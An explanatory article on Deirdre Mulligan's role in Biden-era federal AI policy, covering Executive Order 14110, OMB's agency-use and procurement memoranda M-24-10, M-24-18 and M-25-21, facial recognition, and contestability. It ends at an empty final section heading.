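# Deirdre Mulligan's work on federal AI policy in the Biden White House

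## Mulligan's post at the White House and her part in the AI executive order

Deirdre K. Mulligan is a law and technology scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. She joined the Biden White House in early 2023 and became principal deputy US chief technology officer that June. While she was there, the administration issued an executive order on artificial intelligence, wrote binding rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and encouraged agencies to adopt technical methods for protecting personal data. Mulligan worked on some of this and defended much of it in public. Other officials signed most of the documents, so her title is poor evidence of what she contributed.

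Mulligan trained as a lawyer and in the mid-1990s helped start the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that works on civil liberties online. She told the computing society ACM (2024) that her interest in the field began earlier, during an internship at the legislative office of the American Civil Liberties Union. She moved to Berkeley in 2001, where she directed a law and technology clinic and later joined the School of Information. She studies how law and technical design together can protect privacy, fairness and free expression. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), she and Kenneth Bamberger compared how companies in several countries put vague privacy duties into practice, and found that much depends on privacy officers with access to senior management.

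### Her appointments

Mulligan's first post was deputy US chief technology officer for policy. FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy* reported the appointment in February 2023 and added that she would also advise the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office (NAIIO), which coordinates federal AI work. Alexander Macgillivray, the principal deputy, resigned that June, and FedScoop's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Alexander Macgillivray departs* cited an unnamed source who said Mulligan would take his place.

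Mulligan's job was bigger than the title "deputy" suggests. Macgillivray (2023), in *Remarks of Alexander Macgillivray at the State of the Net Conference*, had described himself as leading the whole office of the chief technology officer. The chief technology officer post was vacant when an interviewer asked Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), about it in a conversation that Ben's Bites circulated. Mulligan led OSTP's technology team, according to Data & Society's *Deirdre Mulligan*, and she also became director of NAIIO.

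Accounts differ on when she left, and some give 2024. The technology team's archived page, which the White House froze when the administration ended, still lists her in both posts. She therefore more likely left in January 2025, though staff pages are not always updated promptly after a resignation.

### What OSTP could and could not do

Congress set up the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president. OSTP also coordinates technology policy across the government, but it cannot give agencies orders. Dean Ball, who worked there under President Trump, told Statecraft that it has no formal power and controls no budget. Binding instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda agencies must follow. The agencies then do the work with their own staff and money. The National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), a coordinating body inside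 OSTP, has a firmer footing than most White House offices because Congress required it in a 2020 law, according to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*.

OSTP's best-known work on AI came out four months before Mulligan arrived. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, of October 2022, sets out five principles for automated systems that affect the public:

- systems should be safe and effective;
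- they should not discriminate;
- people should have control over data about them and protection from abusive data practices;
- people should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributes to outcomes that affect them;
- people should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being who can fix problems.

Although the Blueprint is not binding, Mulligan said in her appointment statement that she aimed at "advancing the privacy and equity priorities set out in the Blueprint". In a second statement, to the University of California research institute CITRIS, she described her research as a search for regulation that leads organisations to protect values through both policy and technical design. A later policy that resembles the Blueprint does not necessarily derive from it, since the Department of Health and Human Services had published a playbook with six similar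 principles in September 2021, a year before the Blueprint appeared.

### How Executive Order 14110 worked

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Most of its operative provisions are numbered paragraphs that name a responsible official, set a deadline in days from signature, and specify what the official must produce. The provision on synthetic DNA in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is an example.

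Some companies make genetic sequences to order, and one worry was that AI could help a customer design a dangerous one. The executive order gave OSTP's director 180 days to write a framework encouraging these companies to screen both the sequences and the buyers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to work with industry on technical specifications. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that follow the framework. This funding condition gave the framework some force, although OSTP could not regulate DNA suppliers.

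*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 150 requirements in the AI executive order. They applied to more than 50 federal bodies, and 72% had a fixed deadline, nearly always within a year. The Commerce Department led 24, and the Executive Office of the President led 25, including 12 led by the Office of Management and Budget.

OSTP's share was mostly supporting work. Its main tasks were these:

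| Subject | OSTP's role | Lead | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Write the framework | OSTP | 180 days |
| Priorities for hiring AI staff | Identify the skills, missions and hiring routes | OSTP and OMB | 45 days |
| AI and Technology Talent Task Force | Coordinate with the convenor | White House deputy chief of staff for policy | 45 days |
| Council on agencies' use of AI | Vice chair | OMB | 60 days |
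| Rules for agencies' use of AI | Coordinate with OMB | OMB | 150 days |
| Tools for applying those rules | Coordinate with NIST | Commerce, through NIST | 90 days after the rules |
| AI and chemical, biological or nuclear threats | Advise | Homeland Security | 180 days |
| Public consultation on privacy reviews | Advise | OMB | 180 days |
| Report on AI in criminal justice | Advise | Attorney General | 365 days |

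The coordinating role on the agency rules probably mattered most. The order told OMB to require safeguards wherever an agency's AI affects people's rights or safety. It listed practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's risk framework, including notice to the public and human review of adverse decisions. Parts of the voluntary Blueprint became instructions to OMB, which can bind agencies. All these tasks went to OSTP's director, Prabhakar. Neither the order nor Mulligan's accounts of it name her as a drafter.

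Hiring accounted for 21 of the order's 150 requirements, more than any other subject. Stanford HAI read this as an admission that the government lacked the expertise to carry out its own instructions, and as a sign of how complicated federal hiring rules are. The personnel office let agencies hire AI specialists directly, without the usual competition, and ran joint recruitment so that several agencies could hire from one set of applicants. Mulligan promoted the campaign in speeches. By October 2024 the White House counted more than 250 AI hires. That was roughly ten for each of the two dozen large departments and agencies the order covered, which was a start but well short of the "surge" the order had called for.

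### How much the agencies completed

The same fact sheet, issued on the order's first anniversary, said that agencies had finished every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in all, on time. Outside checks support much of that claim.

The Stanford researchers looked for public evidence, beyond the White House's own statements, that each task had been completed. At 90 days, the White House listed 21 due requirements as done. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 as fully implemented and eight as under way, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. At 180 days, the researchers could confirm 49 of 69, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. They last updated the tracker in June 2024, so there is no comparable count for the full year. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed a narrower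 set of 13 requirements on management and staffing and found that agencies had fully met all of them (Government Executive, 2024).

An agency may have met its deadline even where Stanford's figures have a gap. Some results were sensitive, such as assessments of risks to critical infrastructure. Others left little public evidence. The Transportation Department, for example, was supposed to set up a working group, but the researchers found no mention of it outside the White House fact sheet.

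A larger problem is that an agency could complete many of the tasks on time without changing how anybody used AI, because the tasks were to start something, such as a task force, a draft or a request for public comment. The White House and Stanford also disagreed on the status of the order's most contested requirement, that AI developers report their safety tests to the government. The White House marked it as done in January 2024. Stanford marked it as in progress, and the Commerce Department did not propose a rule for regular reporting until that September.

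### Her own account of the work

Mulligan gave her fullest public account in February 2024 at State of the Net, an annual internet policy conference. In *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan* (Mulligan, 2024), she said the president had told everyone in the agencies and the White House "to pull every lever", and added, "And I think we did." She was describing the administration's approach to governing as well as praising it. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the administration made a little use of each power it already had, over grants, purchasing, hiring, guidance and enforcement.

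Mulligan also stressed timing. She said governments had spent years catching up with the internet but had a chance to shape AI near its beginning. That requires involving technical people when officials decide whether to use a system at all, and she told ACM that bringing them "into the highest levels of policymaking" was her team's core mission. She argued that engineers can also tell officials when a tool will not solve their problem, and she did not mean that they should sell technology to the government. She had made much the same point in October 2023, two weeks before the order. In *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer Deirdre K. Mulligan*, Mulligan (2023) described a career spent among people who treat design and regulation as equally necessary to protecting rights.

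Mulligan was an official praising her own administration when she told the conference that it was "hitting it out of the park". As support, she cited an unnamed caller who had been awed by the order's reach on civil rights. The speech is good evidence of what she believed and chose to defend, but it does little to show that the policies worked, especially since most of them were a few months old or still in draft.

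The speech also makes it hard to tell who did what. Mulligan's "we" includes the president's staff, OMB, the health department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Work can be credited directly to her only where she says her own team did it. The clearest example in the keynote is police use of facial recognition and predictive algorithms, on which "my team and I" were working with the Justice and Homeland Security departments. Work that OSTP produced during her tenure, such as the DNA framework, was not necessarily hers, since the office had other teams and a director above them all. When another office issued a policy that she then defended, as OMB did with the agency rules, her speeches show only that she supported it. She may well have influenced such texts through OSTP's coordinating role, but calling her their author would require a source for that claim.

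### The objection to the order, and its revocation

Critics thought the order tried to do too much. In its July 2025 plan, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". That criticism is only partly fair to the order, because nearly all of its 150 requirements applied to the government itself. The order directly affected private companies in a few ways, mainly by requiring them to report on very large models, initially defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

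That duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards the needs of national defence. Companies, lobbyists and members of Congress pushed back, according to Stanford HAI's tracker. The legal objection was that a statute about production gives the president no general power to supervise commercial software in peacetime. The administration answered that the Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the new demand as a survey. That argument fits a single round of questions better than the continuing reports the order required on training runs, security measures and test results. Mulligan did not address the point in the keynote or the ACM interview.

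President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies no longer had to complete their unfinished tasks, including some that were not yet due. The National Science Foundation, for example, had until April 2025 to set up four new AI research institutes, and the October fact sheet had reported two. A February 2026 update to *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order* (Werner, 2024) lists the safety reporting and the AI hiring programmes among the initiatives that the new administration paused, restructured or rescinded, but does not specify which of these happened to each.

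Revoking the Biden order did not automatically undo the work finished under it. The published guidelines remained available, and NAIIO was still established by statute. In a second order three days later, Trump told officials to review everything done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. OMB's rules for agencies were separate documents and stayed in force until OMB replaced them in April 2025.

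## Rules for how federal agencies use AI

On 28 March 2024, OMB issued the final version of the agency rules, which Mulligan had defended in draft. Its director, Shalanda Young, signed them as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum better known by its number, M-24-10.

M-24-10 applies to AI use cases, meaning specific situations in which an agency uses AI for a purpose. The same software can therefore need different safeguards in different offices. In its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (Office of Management and Budget, 2024), OMB gave the example of a program that summarises text, which needs different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefits applications.

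### From the inventory to the deadline

Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. At least once a year, it also had to list its AI use cases, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. From 2024 the list also had to show which uses affected people's rights or safety, and how the agency was managing the risks. The Defense Department only had to report totals, and the intelligence agencies were exempt.

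The agency then determined which of its AI uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. A use was rights-impacting if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affected their civil rights, equal opportunities (in housing, credit or work, for instance) or access to critical government services. A use was safety-impacting if the AI's output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

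OMB also listed 14 purposes that it presumed to affect rights and 14 that it presumed to affect safety. The rights list includes forecasting crime, deciding asylum status, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. The safety list includes controlling power grids and the movement of vehicles. Medical diagnosis is on both lists. A chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition, but first had to complete a written risk assessment of that system in its context, and then had to tell OMB within 30 days.

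Every use in either category had to meet nine minimum practices. Before using the AI, the agency had to weigh its benefits against its risks in an impact assessment, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone not involved in its development review the results. While using it, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, address new ones, train staff, keep people in charge of significant decisions, and describe the system publicly in plain language. For rights-impacting uses, the agency also had to check for disparities between demographic groups, consult affected communities, watch for discrimination, notify people who received an adverse decision, offer them human review, and let people opt out.

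An agency that could not comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the AI unless it had an extension or a waiver. It could ask OMB by 15 October for an extension of up to one year, which OMB would not renew. Its chief AI officer could also waive a required practice after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver did not need OMB's approval and had no fixed end date.

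### What OMB changed after the draft

The White House had published the draft for comment in November 2023, and OMB received 208 submissions. Some of OMB's changes to the draft made the rules stricter. Under the draft, agencies would have reported waivers only to OMB. The final text required the chief AI officer to recertify each waiver every year and the agency to publish a summary with its reasons. OMB capped extensions at one year, whereas the draft had allowed any "limited and defined duration". It also added uses to the rights list, including gunshot detection and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent.

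Other changes helped the agencies. OMB moved the deadline from 1 August to 1 December after many commenters called the earlier date too aggressive. The draft would have required notice, where practicable, whenever AI "meaningfully influences" a decision about somebody. The final text dropped "where practicable" but required notice only of adverse decisions. OMB also added "where practicable" to the duty to offer human review. It exempted fraud prevention, cybersecurity and criminal investigations from the opt-out, and allowed a waiver where opting out would cause the agency "undue hardship". On balance, the protections that people could invoke themselves became weaker, while the testing duties stayed almost intact.

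### How much of the Blueprint became binding

Mulligan said in her keynote that the draft guidance and the executive order "further the principles set forth in the blueprint". The final guidance supports her claim well for two of the Blueprint's five principles, partly for two more, and hardly at all for data privacy.

The voluntary expectation that AI systems be safe and effective changed the most, becoming a series of duties for agencies. An agency that could not reduce a system's risks to an acceptable level had to stop using the system.

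Agencies also became required to protect people from discrimination, though only in rights-impacting uses of AI. They had to measure disparities between groups and look for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race. They had to mitigate harmful bias even where it was lawful, but the instruction to stop using the AI applied only to discrimination against groups that federal law protects.

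OMB mostly dropped data privacy from its rules. None of the 15 practices gives people control over their data or limits what an agency collects. Agencies had to document where their data came from, but OMB left privacy to its existing policies, including privacy impact assessments. Its definition of "risks from the use of AI" excludes risks to the privacy of the data that goes into a model.

Agencies had to give notice through the public inventory and through messages to people who received adverse decisions. They had to explain decisions only where existing obligations required it. The last principle, the right to opt out and reach a human being, became a duty with many exceptions.

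M-24-10 cites the Blueprint only as a source of extra practices that agencies were "encouraged" to adopt. Mulligan's verb, "further", was modest enough to be consistent with this, but her audience could easily have thought she meant that the whole Blueprint would soon become binding.

### Facial recognition, step by step

Suppose a federal law enforcement agency wants to identify a suspect by comparing a still from a security camera with a database of faces. The agency lists the use but leaves sensitive details out of the public version of the list. Biometric identification by law enforcement is on the rights list, so all 15 practices apply unless the chief AI officer rules otherwise. The officer might argue that a match is only a lead for investigators to check, and so is not a principal basis for an arrest. A written risk assessment would have to support that argument, and the agency would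 normally have to publish a summary of the ruling.

If the practices apply, the agency has to show that face matching suits the task better than the alternatives. It has to test the software on images like those it will use, which may be dark and blurred. If the vendor won't share its code, the agency can run its own test images through the system and study the results. It must compare accuracy across demographic groups, and it can consult civil society groups instead of the suspect.

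The suspect gets few of the personal protections. The agency can delay notice until shortly before trial, and it does not have to offer an opt-out from a system it uses solely for criminal investigations. The suspect therefore depends mainly on how well the agency tested the software beforehand.

Mulligan's team worked on this subject with the Justice and Homeland Security departments under *Executive Order 14074* (White House, 2022), President Biden's policing order of May 2022. A National Academy of Sciences study supported the work. By her account, the study found significant concerns about equity, privacy and civil liberties and recommended ways for the federal government to address them.

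The departments' *Biometric Technology Report* followed in December 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Executive Order 14074* page. It sets out best practices for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial law enforcement, concentrating on facial recognition because detailed guidelines already existed for DNA, iris and fingerprint matching, as the Department of Justice explained. Janice Kephart of Homeland Security prepared the report, according to Biometric Update's *Federal joint agency report on law enforcement use of biometrics released*. A library listing for the report names OSTP as a joint author. The listing is consistent with what Mulligan said about her team, but it does not show which parts, if any, the team wrote.

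On 17 January 2025, Homeland Security also published test results for eight of its 14 uses of face recognition and face capture, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*. Fully operational systems, such as airport identity checks, worked more than 99% of the time on average, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. This is good evidence about how well the technology works at airports, but much weaker evidence about how well it identifies suspects, because they do not stand still and look into the camera.

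### Objections and OMB's replies

Several commenters thought chief AI officers would have too much freedom to waive the rules, and some wanted OMB to abolish waivers or put time limits on them. OMB relied on publicity instead, requiring agencies to certify waivers annually and publish their reasons. Journalists and campaigners could object to those reasons, but the waiver clause did not explicitly give anyone outside the agency the power to overturn a waiver.

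Commenters also objected to the exclusion of national security systems, which they feared could shield AI used in policing and immigration from the rules. OMB replied that the executive order required the exclusion and that federal law limits which systems qualify. The exclusion was therefore not OMB's choice, but the objection still applies to the president's order.

Critics also complained that agencies would be judging themselves. Some commenters asked OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB said it had other ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to that penalty in advance. It also declined to ban any use, including emotion recognition and predictive policing, because agencies already had to reject AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. That requirement relies heavily on an agency's judgement of a tool it may badly want to keep. The memorandum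 created no rights for the public, so anyone an agency harmed would have had to rely on another law in court.

### What M-25-21 kept and removed

OMB rescinded M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025).

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category, high-impact |
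| Presumed uses | Two lists of 14 | One list of 15 |
| Ruling out a listed use | Risk assessment by the chief AI officer; report to OMB within 30 days | Written notice to the chief AI officer; OMB can ask to see it |
| Minimum practices | 15 | 7 |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Independent review | Separate practice | Merged into the impact assessment |
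| Discrimination | Measure and mitigate disparities between groups | Describe data on protected classes and plans to mitigate unlawful discrimination |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Required | Removed |
| Opt-out | Required, with exceptions | Removed |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
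| Waivers | Allowed on two grounds, with public summaries | Kept |
| Pilots with real users | Covered | Exempt if small, short and certified |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

OMB kept the testing requirements and strengthened them in one respect, by requiring a named official to sign for the risk of each high-impact use. It mainly cut protections that the public could see or use. It also removed some purposes from the list of those presumed to be high-impact, including emotion detection, student monitoring, child custody and the integrity of elections, although such uses can still meet the general definition of high-impact.

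Facial recognition by law enforcement stayed on the list. The agency in the example would still have to test its software, but M-25-21 does not explicitly require comparing accuracy across demographic groups.

### What agencies have reported since

Agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is a 105% increase, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%. The difference comes from the 2024 total, which ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives as about 2,133. Some of the growth probably comes from better reporting. FedScoop found that NASA alone went from a handful of entries to 425. About half of the listed uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global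 Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses, about 12%, as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). They decided another 110 were not high-impact, though OMB's list presumed they were. In 2024, under the old categories, Homeland Security alone reported 18 rights-impacting uses in law enforcement and 18 in facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep govt agency AI inventory*.

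Compliance looks uneven. When FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* examined the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, parts of the department had not finished their assessments. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FEDagent that it was very hard to tell who was doing the oversight or testing. FedScoop found that agencies varied widely in how much they disclosed about high-impact uses. The inventories are self-reported, and Brookings notes that they leave out AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. They give a reasonable picture of where agencies use AI, but they are poor evidence of whether the safeguards work.

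### Regulating uses or regulating models

After leaving office, Mulligan defended the use case as the unit of regulation in a 2026 essay, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, written with Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The three argue that harm arises from AI in combination with the people and organisations around it, so regulators should start from a harm and work backwards to the places where somebody could prevent it.

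Testing a model alone can miss much of this. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but that training can become less effective over long conversations the developers did not anticipate. The essay's main example is sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. Dataset builders can remove such images, model developers can test for them, payment companies can refuse to serve the sellers, and platforms can take the images down.

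Mulligan and her co-authors credit the federal guidance, which built on the Blueprint, with pioneering this approach. They concede part of the complaint about self-judging, acknowledging that agencies test their own systems and decide for themselves how to consult the public. To remedy this, they propose bringing outside experts into the process.

The essay overstates how much of the agency requirements survived under Trump. OMB cut the practices from 15 to seven and removed individual notice and the opt-out, but the essay describes the requirements as "left intact by the Trump Administration" and elsewhere as "reissued". The first phrase is accurate in its context, a passage about agencies testing their own systems, but not for the requirements as a whole. Lynne Parker of Trump's OSTP more accurately called the 2025 documents "revised memos" in Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces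 overhaul of federal AI policy*.

The best argument for rules on models is that agency memoranda do not bind everyone who might misuse a model. OMB can order a department to stop using a system, but it has no such authority over a criminal who uses a model to break into computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can reliably recall them, so the developer may have been the last party able to prevent harm from the model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, consider licensing models in response to possible catastrophic risks, but find that the US Constitution significantly constrains such licensing.

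Model-level rules can also be more efficient because a developer can correct a flaw once for thousands of users, most of whom cannot inspect the model. OMB addressed this lack of access in M-24-10 by letting agencies test a product from the outside when they could not access the vendor's code or data.

By contrast, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. It proposes helping society adapt alongside such controls. Mulligan and her co-authors also call model evaluations necessary but insufficient, so the two groups differ mainly in emphasis.

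For a benefits office or a police agency, the use case is the better unit to regulate, because so much depends on the data, the staff and the person affected. This approach works badly for misuse by people no regulator can reach, including some who make sexual images. The essay's own plan for those images depends partly on model developers.

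## Rules for how federal agencies buy AI

An agency can apply the minimum practices only if it can find out how its AI works, which is often hard when a contractor built the system. Mulligan had written about this difficulty before she joined the White House. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argued that governments were leaving policy decisions to software vendors, often without realising it.

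### How buying software can mean making policy

The developer of a machine-learning system decides on the buyer's behalf what the system should predict, which data to train it on, how many false alarms to tolerate and what staff will see on their screens. Mulligan and Bamberger regard many of these as policy choices because they replace judgements that officials used to make in written rules or case by case.

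Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate how likely an offender was to commit another crime. Such a program could treat gender in several ways, and statistics alone cannot determine which is fair. If women reoffend less often than men with similar records, a program that ignores gender will overstate women's risk. If the program instead ranks women only against other women, and women tend to have lower raw scores, a woman will rank higher than a man with the same raw score.

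Wisconsin said that it compared each offender with a group of the same gender. But when Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, no court could establish how the program used gender. In 2017 the US Solicitor General conceded that using gender in such tools raised a serious constitutional question. He still advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the Court declined it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about the choice, and concluded that the state had left it to the vendor.

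Mulligan and Bamberger blame the way governments buy software. Purchasing law promotes good prices, fair bidding, innovation and competition, but it doesn't require anyone to ask what values are built into a product, and it generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies in 23 states were using. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm and details of its development.

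If officials had made the same choices in a regulation, administrative law, which forbids agencies to act arbitrarily, would have required them to give reasons, draw on relevant expertise and make the political choices visible. Contracting is largely exempt from these procedures. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, Mulligan and Bamberger would decide which systems need them anyway by asking, as courts do, whether the choice limits the agency's future discretion and whether it has legal consequences. Systems for an agency's internal business would usually fall outside this test.

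For the rest, they want agencies to justify the system's goals, the variable it predicts and the type of model it uses. They propose pools of technical experts to advise agencies, published impact assessments, and "contestable design", which would let people challenge an automated decision effectively and let officials question and revise the system behind it. For example, a sentencing tool might show the judge which comparison group produced a score and what the score would have been with another group.

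The COMPAS case supports the factual part of this argument well. The legal part is more doubtful, because a court would have to treat choices built into a product as if the agency had made them in a rule, despite the exemption for contracting. Wisconsin is also an awkward example because the federal Administrative Procedure Act does not bind state courts. The article is more convincing as a proposal for how agencies should buy AI than as an account of what the law already required.

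### From advice to binding terms

OMB began by recommending, in M-24-10 (March 2024), that agencies obtain documentation of a product's abilities, limits and training data, test vendors' claims in the setting where they would use the product, and monitor it after purchase. That same month, OMB published a request for information asking what access vendors might give agencies, which tests agencies and vendors should each run, and what contract terms would support notice and appeals (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, *Challenging the Machine*, 2024).

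OMB then issued binding rules in memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). Young signed it on 24 September, and OMB released it on 3 October, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). The memorandum did not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies, or common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors. Its strictest terms applied only to rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses.

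An agency buying face-matching software for investigations would have had to involve its experts on AI, privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity as well as its purchasing staff. Its senior privacy official had to take part before the agency invited bids. The agency also had to tell vendors in the invitation, where practicable, that the use was rights-impacting.

The contract then had to give the agency the information it needed to comply with M-24-10. OMB listed eight kinds to consider, including the source of the training data, the input features, known limitations and performance for different demographic groups. For face matching, OMB also advised agencies to have vendors submit their software to NIST for evaluation, keep detailed logs, and return only candidates above a minimum similarity score. It told agencies to bar vendors from using government data to train commercial AI without consent.

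When the agency ran its own tests, it had to use its own data and, where practicable, keep that data from the vendor so the vendor couldn't prepare for the test. It could let the vendor run the tests instead if the results were detailed enough for someone else to check. The contract had to allow regular monitoring, such as every quarter. Where practicable, it also had to require the vendor to disclose serious incidents, normally within 72 hours.

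OMB also wanted agencies to be able to leave a vendor. Vendors can make switching expensive by keeping data in their own formats or charging customers to move it. Where relevant and practicable, contracts had to include training for agency staff, ways to move data and models elsewhere, clear licences and transparent pricing.

Contracts for chatbots and similar tools for general use across an agency had extra terms. Vendors had to make realistic synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as synthetic, and document their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). They also had to make best efforts to filter known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images out of their training data.

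### How M-24-18 compares with the article

| What the article asked for | What M-24-18 provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A focus on systems that affect the public | Strictest terms for rights- and safety-impacting uses | Met |
| Standard questions about how a system works | Eight kinds of vendor information to consider | Met for those uses |
| Shared pools of technical experts | Experts within each agency; shared templates and lessons | Partly met |
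| Published impact assessments | Vendor information for M-24-10's assessments, but no duty to publish them | Partly met |
| Systems that staff can question and revise | Monitoring, and optional terms on retraining or returning to an earlier version | Partly met |
| Written reasons for accepting a vendor's design choices | No such duty | Absent |
| Public involvement in the purchase | No such duty; M-24-10 separately required consultation on some uses | Absent |

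A federal agency buying a tool like COMPAS under these rules would probably have learned whether gender was an input, because OMB's list included input features. It could also have compared results for men and women. But M-24-18 did not require the agency to explain why it had accepted the vendor's method. OMB did much more to inform agencies than to open their choices to the public, and Mulligan and Bamberger had wanted both.

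These similarities do not show that Mulligan shaped the text. OMB says it consulted other agencies but does not say who took part, and the text's footnotes do not cite the article. Congress had also asked for rules on buying AI before she arrived, in a 2022 law.

### The contestability workshop

Mulligan's connection to a workshop on contestability in government AI is better documented. Susan Landau of Tufts University, James Dempsey of Berkeley and Stanford, Ece Kamar of Microsoft and Steven Bellovin of Columbia University convened the workshop on 24 and 25 January 2024. The National Science Foundation hosted it and funded it jointly with the Hewlett Foundation.

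The participant list includes four OSTP staff (Benjamin DellaRocca, Jeremy Epstein, Alan Mislove and Diane Staheli), but not Mulligan. The organisers thank her, Epstein and Mislove for useful suggestions during the planning, but take sole responsibility for the recommendations. Dempsey had been executive director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology when Mulligan was a faculty director there, so any ideas they shared did not necessarily come through the White House.

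The organisers made 17 recommendations. They wanted agencies to tell the public before adopting an automated system, and to tell individuals when it was used in deciding their case. They also wanted agencies to test systems on real cases, keep enough records to reproduce any challenged decision, and be ready to abandon a system whose decisions people cannot contest.

Landau and colleagues also applied these recommendations to systems that only advise officials. For example, if a loan officer may lend only to people with credit scores above 580, a score of 580 in effect determines the refusal, even though a human issues it.

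They wanted contracts to make contestability a core feature and to stop vendors from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. They criticised OMB's M-24-10 for not saying that vendors' documentation must be public and for leaving the algorithm itself off the list of things to obtain. They also wanted federal officials to require contestability from states that run federal programmes, and they wanted the government to train staff centrally.

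Federal policy adopted part of this. M-24-10 required real-world testing, consultation and notice of adverse decisions, although OMB had published its draft before the workshop met. In M-24-18, OMB told agencies to share lessons and, where practicable, to get vendors' help with notices and appeals. M-24-18 did not bar trade-secrecy claims, require agencies to be able to reproduce individual decisions, or extend the rules to states. It therefore did not require an agency to hand over information it held that someone needed for an appeal.

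### Whether purchasing duties slow agencies down

Critics usually object that such rules cause delay. In a White House (2025) statement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office said agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Paperwork can also favour large vendors, which write their documentation once and reuse it for many contracts.

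OMB had anticipated some of this. It matched the information agencies demanded from vendors to the risk of the AI, and urged agencies to run pilots and split large projects into smaller contracts. The terms on moving data should also help small companies by making it easier for agencies to switch vendors. But M-24-18 did not last long enough to test either side's case. Its terms for rights- and safety-impacting uses applied for four months, and those for other AI applied only to solicitations issued in its last eleven days.

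Stricter rules may also lead staff to avoid formal purchasing. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, many of whom found competitive bidding cumbersome. Cities often acquired AI through small card purchases, donations, free tools or new features in existing contracts. In an earlier case, New Orleans police used predictive software donated by Palantir without council members' knowledge. Federal agencies may behave differently, but the finding is a good reason to have separate rules on use, which apply however an agency obtained its AI.

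### What replaced M-24-18

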